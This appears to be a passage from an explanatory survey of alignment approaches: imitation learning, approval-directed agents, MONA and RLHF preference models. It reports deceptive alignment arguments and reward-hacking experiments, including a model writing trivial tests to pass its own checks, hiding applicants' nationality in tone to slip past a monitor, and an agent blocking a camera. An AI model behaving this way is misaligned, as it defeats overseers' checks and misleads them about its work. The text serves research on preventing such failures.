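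Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. Each choice has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits once the evidence is 100 to 1 that the recommendations no longer follow the pattern they like. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients made requests on three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help with about 4 per cent of requests.

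The main theorem shows that an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Nobody has to list the dangerous events in advance. But the demonstrator must be one of the models the imitator started with, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The world must also respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it, and a client who dislikes dealing with machines would break that condition. α also has to be well below the probability that the imitator initially gave to the true model, and the programmers can only estimate that probability.

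Choosing a tiny α is safer, but it weakens the theorem that limits how often the imitator asks for help. In the restaurant example, if all models start out equally probable, the chance that the true model ever drops off the shortlist is at most about five in a billion. The theorem bounds the sum of the cubes of the imitator's asking probabilities. Here that bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768. So the theorem doesn't explain why the imitator needed so little help. Cohen and colleagues call this part of their result a weakness.

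### Whether imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a broader and less formal argument. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from one. Training an imitator discourages such differences.

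One weakness is that no human has had the chance to take such control by superhuman means, so we have no record of what people would do with that chance. A comment on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* raises the related concern that people, and therefore copies of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. An imitator with roughly human abilities is unlikely to get that much power, but then its safety comes partly from its limited abilities and not only from its resemblance to a person.

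Most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are that part of the imitator might develop its own aims and take over. They name and discuss six arguments. Two come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk: the Attention Director Argument of 2008 and the Rational Subroutine Argument of 2023. The others are Christiano's Cartesian Demon Argument, David Krueger's Simplicity of Optimality Argument, the Deceptive Alignment Argument of Evan Hubinger and colleagues, and the Character Destiny Argument, which Cohen and Hutter draw from a short story by Gwern Branwen.

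Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argued that because people plan, a flexible system that learns to copy their decisions, and favours simple explanations, should learn something like human planning, but probably not an exact copy. For example, a person might plan over a limited period, and the system might learn the same kind of planning without the limit. It could then have reason to seek power that the person never sought. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, and accepted that small errors of imitation might be harmless or that designers could choose models incapable of such planning.

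Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data. People fall short of the best possible plan in almost everything they do, and even their most careful work is nothing like taking over the world to be certain of success. A model that predicted human behaviour in most situations and perfect optimisation in a few would be more complicated than one that predicted human behaviour throughout. This is a good answer if the data show which kind of planner produced them. It is weaker for Krueger's example, because someone who plans ten years ahead and someone who plans a thousand might write the same emails this week. A system trained on those emails could learn either kind of planning, much as either of two rewards can explain the commuter's bus rides.

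The Deceptive Alignment Argument is about what could happen if training produces a network with a goal-seeking part, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent would understand that training will alter it if the network predicts badly, so it would let the network imitate people well until training ends, then pursue its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that this might happen. Their examples concerned reinforcement learning, but Cohen and Hutter report that Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of training.

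Cohen and Hutter doubt that an imitator would develop such a subagent. To help with prediction, a subagent only needs to understand the computation it belongs to, which finishes before the next adjustment to the network. Believing that it runs on a computer on Earth and will still exist next week would not help. They also argue that training would gradually remove the subagent. Some other part of the network must work out what a person would do, and the subagent only approves the answer during training. A part that always approves would do equally well, so training should use the subagent's share of the network for something more useful. They say this argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design and is harder to make when the two parts overlap.

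Cohen and Hutter answer the Attention Director Argument in a similar way. Yudkowsky worried that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices might seek control of the world to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that these choices have never had a visible effect outside the computer before a prediction was complete, so the simplest account is that the choices affect only the computation.

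According to the Rational Subroutine Argument, a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which could plan to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter point out that a system can produce a plan without carrying it out. For example, a routine that computes which emails a person would send to order computer parts doesn't send them. If engineers connect the imitator to a real email account, it will send the emails, but they will be the ones a person would have written.

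Christiano argues that a very general predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data and will insert a few well-timed errors to gain influence over our world. If the predictor gave this hypothesis enough weight, it would reproduce the errors. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would have to choose our world from among many, and that a hypothesis that picks out our world directly is simpler. Christiano thinks his argument is possibly, but not probably, correct for the AI systems that people will build. Cohen and Hutter say that he seems to have accepted one of their points about complexity, though later conversations left the matter unclear.

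In the Character Destiny Argument, a system comes to believe it is writing the story of an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Branwen presented this as plausible enough to discuss, not as likely. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so a faithful copy of the author would only write a story about an AI doing so.

### When an exact copy is impossible

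These replies rely on the imitator being good at imitation. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considers a machine that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and so can't copy them exactly. He had thought imitation more sensible than it first appears, because a machine that does only what its user would do won't carry out an elaborate plan to take over the world unless the user would.

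His counterexample is a robot that learns to stack blocks. The human stacks them in about three seconds 95 per cent of the time and knocks them over the other 5 per cent. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If it always stacks slowly, it never matches what the human does, whereas if it always knocks the blocks over, it matches 5 per cent of the time. By several natural measures of similarity, the best available imitation is therefore to fail every time. But the human wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, even though the human has never done so.

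An imitation objective rewards resemblance to the demonstrator, and when the learner can't fully match the demonstrator, the closest match may leave out the part that mattered. The conservative imitator's guarantee also no longer holds if the true demonstrator is not among its models, and the errors that Rohatgi and colleagues studied grow when a language model can't represent its source. Christiano's example is worse in one respect, because the robot can do the job and the objective steers it away from doing so. He thought it sensible to fall back on maximising either a reward inferred from behaviour or a rater's score for each action, but he also looked for a way to repair imitation.

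In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he proposes that the human perform the task in a way the machine can copy. The method is a game with three players. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI system learning the task, and Eva is a second AI system that tries to tell their work apart. Hugh and Arthur each try to make Eva mistake their work for the other's, but Hugh must always complete the task. In the block example, Eva could recognize Hugh by his quick stacking, so he would slow down to ten seconds. Arthur could then copy him, and would have to stop knocking the blocks over, since Hugh always succeeds.

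Arthur is trained only to be mistaken for Hugh, not to get results in the world. Christiano argues that this makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. Hugh would hardly ever choose a catastrophic action, so if Eva can recognise one, she could tell that Arthur chose it.

The method can teach only what Hugh and Arthur can both do in the same way. Christiano calls this the intersection of their abilities, and it can be smaller than what either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh must understand what lets her tell him from Arthur, which may take trial and error or explanations from Eva. The procedure takes a lot of human work, so Christiano suggests running it on a small share of decisions and letting Arthur act alone on the rest. Going beyond the intersection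 would require further rounds of training with AI assistance, and he was uncertain how often that would work.

### Imitation in language models

Language models in 2026 still begin by imitating human text, but developers then train them further. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement learning agents kept close to a "base policy" that only predicts. The later training rewards a model for responses that score well and penalises it for moving too far from the base policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

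Cohen and Hutter's safety case therefore doesn't apply to the finished models. They contrast imitators, which are trained to be as human-like as possible, with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible. They consider the existential risk from such agents serious. Whether pure imitators could match or exceed the people they learn from is a separate dispute, but developers have not relied on imitation alone.

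Cohen and colleagues show that the penalty can fail to keep a model close to human behaviour if the base policy is a Bayesian predictor of a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, such a predictor has little evidence of what the person would do, so it gives some probability to many actions. If the base policy gives an action probability p, always choosing that action adds log(1/p) to the penalty. For an action the person would never take, a penalty based on the person's true policy would be infinite. But if the predictor gives that action a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty is only about 6.9, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the predictor with the conservative imitator, which gives no probability to an action if any of its shortlisted models gives it zero probability, and asks a person for help instead.

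## Approval: choosing the action an overseer would rate highest

People can often judge actions that they would never take themselves. Someone who always stacks blocks quickly, for example, can still see that a slower robot should take its time and not knock them over. A designer can therefore ask people for judgments instead of demonstrations. Christiano proposed a design of this kind in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on Arbital, he again calls the AI system Arthur and the human Hugh, but Hugh is now an overseer who rates the actions Arthur might take.

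### The procedure

For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give it after considering it at length. He then takes the action with the highest expected rating. If H(a) is Hugh's considered rating of action a, on a scale from 0 to 1, Arthur chooses the action that maximises

E[H(a)]

where E means the expected value, given what Arthur knows. Hugh usually rates nothing himself, because Arthur predicts what he would say. One Hugh can therefore oversee many Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend longer on each decision than a real one could afford. He can also have assistants, powerful computers or the benefit of hindsight. He can even rate small internal decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next.

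If Arthur could answer questions in ordinary language, the designer could have him ask how good Hugh would think each action was if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano chose a few hours because longer reflection might change Hugh. After a very long time, he might care less about the real world or decide that it was a simulation. A few hours at a desk under normal conditions would keep the imagined Hugh close to the real one.

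Arthur doesn't need to split Hugh's rating into a belief and a preference. Suppose the misinformed commuter is the overseer, and a travel assistant considers suggesting the train. If the commuter answered immediately, they would rate the suggestion poorly because they think there is no train. Given a few hours, they would probably look up the timetable and rate it highly. A commuter who likes the bus could read the same timetable and still rate the suggestion poorly. Long consideration therefore partly separates false beliefs from preferences, but only for mistakes the overseer would discover in the time allowed.

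### The bridge

Arthur often can't tell exactly how Hugh would rate an action, so the size of the ratings matters as well as their order. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose the alternative is a detour. The table compares two ways for Hugh to rate the options, using illustrative figures for the detour.

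| Hugh's method | Action | Rating if the bridge would hold (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action gets 1, any other gets 0 | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Ratings reflect how good the result is | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur crosses, because crossing is probably the best action and the ratings don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. If the ratings instead reflect how good the results are, Arthur takes the detour whenever its rating is above 0.99, which means the inconvenience matters less than a hundredth as much as a collapse.

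Hugh could also rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time, giving crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. This is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities he is considering.

### How errors in the design play out

Christiano's main argument for approval is that mistakes in the design do less damage than mistakes in a goal. A powerful system with the wrong goal has reason to hide the problem and work against its users. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur becomes a careless assistant, and Hugh soon notices. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of his intelligence goes to waste, but people can fix that by trial and error.

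In *Act based agents*, a related Arbital essay, Christiano argues that an AI can start with an imperfect account of its user's wishes. He compares the accounts that are good enough to a massive crater, with the right one as a target inside it. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that users don't want an AI to kill them. A system that starts with any of these accounts will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which should eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

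Choosing actions by approval also locks in few design decisions. A goal-seeking system may never correct a bad goal, starting assumption or decision rule. Arthur responds to an unforeseen situation in whatever way Hugh would approve of, so the designers don't have to decide the response in advance. Arthur will change how he reasons, or even switch to a better overseer, if Hugh would approve. He will also search for flaws in his own design if Hugh would want him to.

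Carelessness is a mild error because it doesn't favour any particular harmful action. Christiano describes a worse error, in which the designers accidentally specify another intelligent overseer instead of Hugh. That overseer would have reason to approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since Hugh would otherwise find the bug and fix it. Christiano thinks this mistake is unlikely, because a failed attempt to describe Hugh probably won't describe a different mind of similar intelligence. Arthur's freedom to change overseers carries a similar risk, since Hugh might approve of a successor who had deceived him.

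### Present judgment and later ratings

Whether Arthur has a reason to manipulate Hugh depends on when Hugh gives the rating. Suppose two assistants are planning the commuter's mornings. The first chooses the plan the commuter would rate highest now, while the second chooses the plan that will lead the commuter to give the highest rating afterwards. Both consider hiding the railway timetable and praising buses until the commuter gives every bus ride full marks. The commuter would rate this plan 0 now but would rate its results 1 after being manipulated, so only the second assistant has a reason to carry it out.

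Abram Demski places this distinction in a sequence of problems and remedies in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). A system that tries to maximise its predicted future reward has an incentive to tamper with the source of that reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading, a term that comes from the idea of wiring an electrode to the brain's pleasure centre. The remedy is to judge plans by the system's current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function then scores badly, because it achieves nothing of value by the current function. But if the function measures how much a human likes the result, the system can raise its score by manipulating the human, which is the hard problem of wireheading. An approval-directed agent applies the same remedy again and judges plans by the human's current opinion.

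In one of Christiano's versions, Hugh's present judgment is easily confused with his later judgment. Arthur learns from examples in this version. He records his observations and any ratings that Hugh chooses to enter, and takes the action for which he predicts the highest rating. Christiano argues that Arthur won't try to manipulate the ratings, because he only predicts them. But Hugh may enter a rating after Arthur has acted, and Christiano acknowledges that the rating can depend on what Arthur did. Someone else might also enter false ratings, and Arthur could begin to act on them as soon as he expected them. Christiano calls the version promising but wouldn't use it where the stakes are high.

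### When the highest rating is a mistake

Using Hugh's present judgment removes Arthur's reason to change Hugh's mind later, but that judgment can also be wrong. Choosing the top-rated action is still maximisation, and a thorough search tends to find the actions that Hugh overrates. Suppose Hugh would rate 999 of 1,000 proposals sensibly, none of them above 0.9, and would mistakenly give a harmful one a rating of 1. Arthur would pick the harmful proposal every time, while an agent that chose at random would pick it once in a thousand decisions on average.

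Christiano replies that Arthur's internal decisions can follow approval too. Arthur might run a calculation because it will help him find highly rated actions, or because Hugh would approve of running it. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for gaps in his own judgment, so Arthur wouldn't carry one out if he chose calculations by whether Hugh would approve of them. Approval can't guide every step, though, because a program would have to move data in its memory to consult Hugh about moving data. Christiano answers that goal-seeking systems also run on fixed instructions at the lowest level. Arthur can follow simple rules without thinking about approval, as long as someone chose the rules because they lead to approved behaviour.

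This makes Arthur less likely to seek out Hugh's errors, but Hugh can still misjudge an internal step as easily as an outward action. The reply also requires control over how Arthur thinks, and designers have little such control if they select systems only by their behaviour. In the essay, Christiano concluded that such selection would probably not produce approval-directed agents, though he later withdrew that conclusion. He thought the most important question for further work was probably whether anyone could realistically build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-seeking inside it.

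A real overseer couldn't supply all the necessary judgments. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Useful amounts of AI work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations, and the plans would be expressed in terms of the AI's own world model, which people can't read. A learned stand-in would have to rate them, and its ratings might differ from the real Hugh's.

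Demski describes a similar difficulty in teaching a machine what counts as building a bridge. People label examples of success, and the machine looks for a concept that fits the labels. The concept "situations that people labelled as successes during this training" will always fit at least as well as "building a bridge", and more labels of the same kind can't separate the two. A model trained on Hugh's recorded ratings could likewise learn the rating process, including its errors, rather than what Hugh would think on reflection. Demski suggests asking people to judge the machine's candidate concepts, perhaps using imaginary worlds in which nobody is labelling anything. The machine would then have to explain its concepts in terms people understand.

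Even a faithful copy of Hugh's judgment may be unable to evaluate the AI's plan. Byrnes imagines an AI that is inventing nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase is made up, but if it were real, Hugh wouldn't understand it, so a copy of his judgment couldn't evaluate the idea either. In *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that these systems have only as much foresight as their users, though he hopes AI assistance can improve the users' foresight.

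### MONA

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned approval into a training method and tested it against ordinary reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. The method aims to prevent hacks that need at least two steps, such as blocking a camera and then doing something the camera would have recorded. People may miss these hacks because no single step earns the reward.

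Ordinary reinforcement learning counts expected later rewards as part of an action's value, so the agent gets credit for anything that sets them up, including tricks that nobody has thought of. MONA leaves those later rewards out. In situation s, it trains the agent to choose the action a that maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval reward, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but their steps have to look useful to the overseer. Blocking the camera earns no credit from what happens later, so training encourages it only if the overseer sees some merit in it.

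Farquhar and colleagues proved that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later situation and reward. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only its immediate situation and the rewards for its current action. It can therefore still gain by making its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

### The tests

Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods the same rewards in each of three test environments. The methods differed in whether later rewards influenced the training of earlier steps.

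In *Test-driven Development*, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of these tests that the code passed. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it.

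After about 500 training steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The model did well on its own tests but badly on the researchers' better, held-back tests. The model trained with MONA did worse on its own tests but better on the held-back ones, and its code for the sorting problem sorted the list. The comparison covered ten training runs for each method.

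In a 2025 episode of AXRP, Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, why MONA avoided easy tests, since an easy test can be correct. Lindner thought the main reason was probably that the automatic rater gave thorough tests higher ratings, even though it was instructed to judge only correctness. The team hadn't tried rewarding correctness alone, so the result may depend on a rater that can recognise, to some extent, what a good test looks like. Lindner considers such a rater a reasonable model of a human overseer, who might miss a scheme but still find its first step odd.

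In *Loan Application*, the model summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was

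0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

MONA scored close to 0.4, while ordinary reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly. Both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the score fell sharply under ordinary reinforcement learning but stayed about the same under MONA.

The model under ordinary training had learned to express nationality through tone. Given a Welsh teacher and an English teacher, each with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, its summary for the Welsh teacher mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio, while its summary for the English teacher included a warning about very little disposable income. The monitor did not detect this, but the monitor also seems to have had little influence on the results. The researchers once accidentally reversed its reward, so that mentioning nationality earned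 a bonus, and the outcome was much the same. This test is therefore better evidence for removing later rewards than for adding approval.

*Camera Dropbox* is a 4-by-4 grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. The researchers calculated the approval reward from a policy that did the task properly, and added random noise in some tests.

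*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data that the original team released. With a neural-network agent, ordinary training ended in reward hacking 91.5 per cent of the time and in the intended behaviour 7.7 per cent. Under MONA, the rates were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. In another of the original team's experiments, an agent that always blocked the camera when training began learned to stop doing so under MONA.

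### Approval that depends on outcomes

An approval reward that looks reasonable can undo these benefits. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and based approval on how good the copy's decision was. The agent could no longer coordinate with a later version of itself, but it learned a tone that swayed the fixed copy, and the decisions again depended on nationality. The overseer therefore has to judge whether an action seems likely to help, without checking its results.

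A similar problem can return when the overseer consults better forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who uses a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders expected it to succeed.

### The cost in performance

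MONA usually earns less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it doesn't try to maximise the total. In the loan test the designers wanted the lower score, because getting the higher one required using nationality. The lost reward matters more when a surprising strategy is a good one. AlphaGo's Move 37, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because people didn't foresee its value.

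They also proved that MONA finds the best policy if the approval reward equals the future reward the best policy could expect after each action. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. A designer can make up for poor foresight by letting the agent optimise over several steps. This helped in *Camera Dropbox* when the approval reward was noisy, but it also made camera-blocking more likely. The agent could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes, but designers won't usually know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires.

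Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the systems of that time, because they thought people could still detect and fix reward hacking in them. In a blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah add that MONA offers no guarantee even for the more capable systems. Each step towards a harmful result might look best to the overseer at the time. An agent might also have goals of its own and take a step that commits its future self to them, even though training gives it no incentive to do so.

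### Fooling the overseer in one step

MONA doesn't address hacks that need only one step. For example, the coding model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test's input and returned the expected answer. The researchers prevented this with a penalty for long code, which worked because they knew what to look for.

On AXRP, Filan described researcher Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer can imagine the future wrongly. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer approves because they picture a finished book that sells well, without realising that it would be propaganda for AI. Training would then encourage a harmful long-term plan through approval alone. Removing later rewards doesn't help, because the error is in the overseer's forecast.

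A commenter on the blog post worried that agents would learn to impress their judges without getting anything done. Shah replied that a fairly weak agent would probably be inefficient but not useless. For example, if the agent is supposed to book a restaurant table, an inattentive overseer might approve of clicking on "Menu", but at the next step the overseer can see what happened and approve of going back. This answers the worry for mistakes that are visible one step later, but the overseer in Ngo's example may not notice the propaganda until much later.

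*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) suggests that learned overseers have trouble with single steps too. The researchers trained a language model to write one reply at a time, with a reward model scoring each reply. The language model exploited the scoring with habits such as stacking several questions together. It used some of the same tricks when trained on whole conversations, even though the reward model could then see its earlier replies. The researchers' remedy was to penalise such patterns, which requires identifying them first.

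Heath tested learned approval in *Camera Dropbox*. The original approval reward came from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced it with the difference between the predictions of two simple models, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict reward hacking. In the best reported run, the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under the original approval reward.

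The absence of hacking in that run is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack it. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. More training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. Heath also repeated the original comparison using the released neural-network results, so the repetition doesn't show that a fresh training run would give the same figures.

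### The argument from pride

Approval sometimes seems to guide people, which Byrnes offers as a different kind of evidence that it could guide a capable mind. Christiano's plan for building approval-directed agents is iterated distillation and amplification, which repeatedly trains AI systems with help from earlier ones. Byrnes doubts that this plan would work well, but he thinks the idea of approval may be worth keeping.

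His example is Alex, who takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines what Hugh would think of it now, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. The plan feels bad to Alex even if he is sure it would succeed.

In Byrnes's account, the imagined Hugh plays the same role in Alex's thinking as the present overseer does in Demski's approval-directed agent. Byrnes attributes the feeling to Approval Reward, his name for a proposed part of the brain's innate reward system that makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be. He argues that if human brains can work this way, an AI with a similar design might too. The imagined overseer might then care about a broader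 set of traits, such as honesty, loyalty and obedience.

Readers questioned how far the comparison holds. One suggested that people avoid deceiving those they admire because discovery would turn the other person against them. Byrnes replied to a related point that people sometimes act on their self-image even when they are confident nobody will ever find out. Another reader asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. Pride doesn't seem to correct this drift, since Alex is influenced by his belief about Hugh's values, which may be wrong.

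Pride also does little to help an overseer understand a difficult plan. Byrnes notes that a physicist might be guided by the imagined approval of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom could assess string theory. Such approval could discourage the physicist from faking a result, but it couldn't help them judge whether the theory was right. Byrnes also accepts that Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives outweighed his pride. He says he doesn't know whether the comparison can solve the problems posed by the learned stand-in and the overseer's limited knowledge, and that he has no plan for building a safe AI from it.

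## Judgments of outcomes: learning from the results people prefer

People who can't tell in advance whether a plan will work can often tell afterwards whether it did. Learning from outcome judgments relies on this by having people compare finished results and training the system to produce the kind they prefer. Approval-directed agents, by contrast, need ratings of actions that nobody has taken yet. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gave learning from outcome judgments its standard form, which researchers now call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

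### From comparisons to a reward

In their experiments, an agent played Atari games or controlled a simulated robot, and a person watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person chose the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict a reward for every moment, and the sum of these over a clip A is its reward r(A). The predicted choice between two clips is

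P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the clips have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn the predicted reward, and the agent's new behaviour supplies the next clips.

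Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, and chess ratings predict the results of games in much the same way. It is also the noisily rational choice rule with two options and β set to 1. The designer therefore still makes an assumption about how people choose between two clips, but not about how they would plan a task themselves. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

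The raters were contractors who received one or two sentences of instruction per task and typically took three to five seconds per comparison. They spent no more than about five hours on any experiment and judged less than 1 per cent of what the agents did. This was enough to teach the agents most of the tasks without showing them the true score. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it was unclear how to write a reward function by hand.

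### The case for judging results

People can often recognise a good result that they could not produce. A person cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot whose body is nothing like a human one, but can see whether the robot landed upright. For language models, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that only imitates people would repeat it in about half of its answers on the subject, but raters who know it is false can train the model to stop. Raters can also train the model to favour the rare good code in its training data over the common mistakes.

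People's choices between results can even distinguish commuters who behave identically. Suppose each commuter compares full records of two mornings, one by bus and one by train. The misinformed commuter, who wants speed, will choose the train morning because the record shows that the train was running. A commuter who likes the bus will choose the bus morning. The designer doesn't need to know what either believed beforehand.

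This works only if the records are complete and the commuter trusts them. If the records ended at the bus stop and the station, the misinformed commuter would have to imagine the rest and would choose the bus.

### What people compare in a clip

Clips of one or two seconds nearly always stop before the end. The formula above assumes that people add up the rewards within the clip and ignore what comes before and after. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge how good the decisions were. They measure this by the clip's regret, which in a task without chance events is

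regret = V*(start) − (Σr + V*(end))

Here Σr is the reward within the clip, and V* is the most reward anyone could still obtain from a given situation. A clip has zero regret if every decision in it is the best available. The probability of preferring clip A to clip B is then σ(regret(B) − regret(A)).

One of their examples has two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before an unavoidable crash. In the second, the car is already close to crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The first clip has the higher summed reward, 0 against −1. But its regret is 0 − (0 − 100) = 100, while the second clip's regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. Most people would presumably prefer the second clip, as the regret model predicts.

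To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid, with every reward expressed in dollars. They collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people and scored each model by its average prediction error. Lower is better, and guessing scores 0.69. The summed-reward model scored 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. With enough data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce.

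Comparisons based on summed reward can also fail to identify the best policy, even in theory. Suppose the van's reward is -1 for every step until it arrives. Adding 2 to the reward for each step makes it +1, and the best policy is then never to arrive. This change adds the same amount to any two clips of the same length, so comparisons based on summed reward can't show which version is right. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies.

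However, the regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. V*(end) is in effect the rater's forecast of what could happen next, so false beliefs about the world can distort a judgment even if the rater sees everything in the clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the common case in which people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by summed reward. The algorithm then learns how far each action falls short of the best one and treats that figure as the reward.

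The two models agree if both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to the same question nearly meet these conditions, so the choice of model matters less for a chatbot that answers once than for a robot or a long conversation.

### When the rater misses a fault

A complete answer can still mislead its reader. Suppose a correct answer is worth 3 to a rater and polished writing adds 1. Answer A is polished but has a hidden fault, so it is worth 1. Answer B is plain and correct, so it is worth 3. A rater who found the fault would prefer B 88 per cent of the time.

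Suppose the rater misses the fault and thinks each answer has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. A then seems worth 0.9 × 3 + 1 = 3.7 and B seems worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the rater prefers A 73 per cent of the time. The reward model learns that A is worth 1 more than B, although B is worth 2 more. More comparisons from raters with the same blind spot would only make the wrong figure more precise. A rater who likes polish and doesn't care about correctness would also prefer A 73 per cent of the time. These comparisons can't distinguish that rater's preference for polish from the first rater's mistake, just as bus rides can't distinguish the two commuters.

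*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for raters who see only part of what happened. In the paper's model, the rater sees an observation, such as a log file, assigns probabilities to the events that could have produced it, and judges by the average value of those events. Ordinary RLHF does not account for this step, so, given unlimited comparisons, it learns how good events look to the rater and trains the system to make them look as good as possible.

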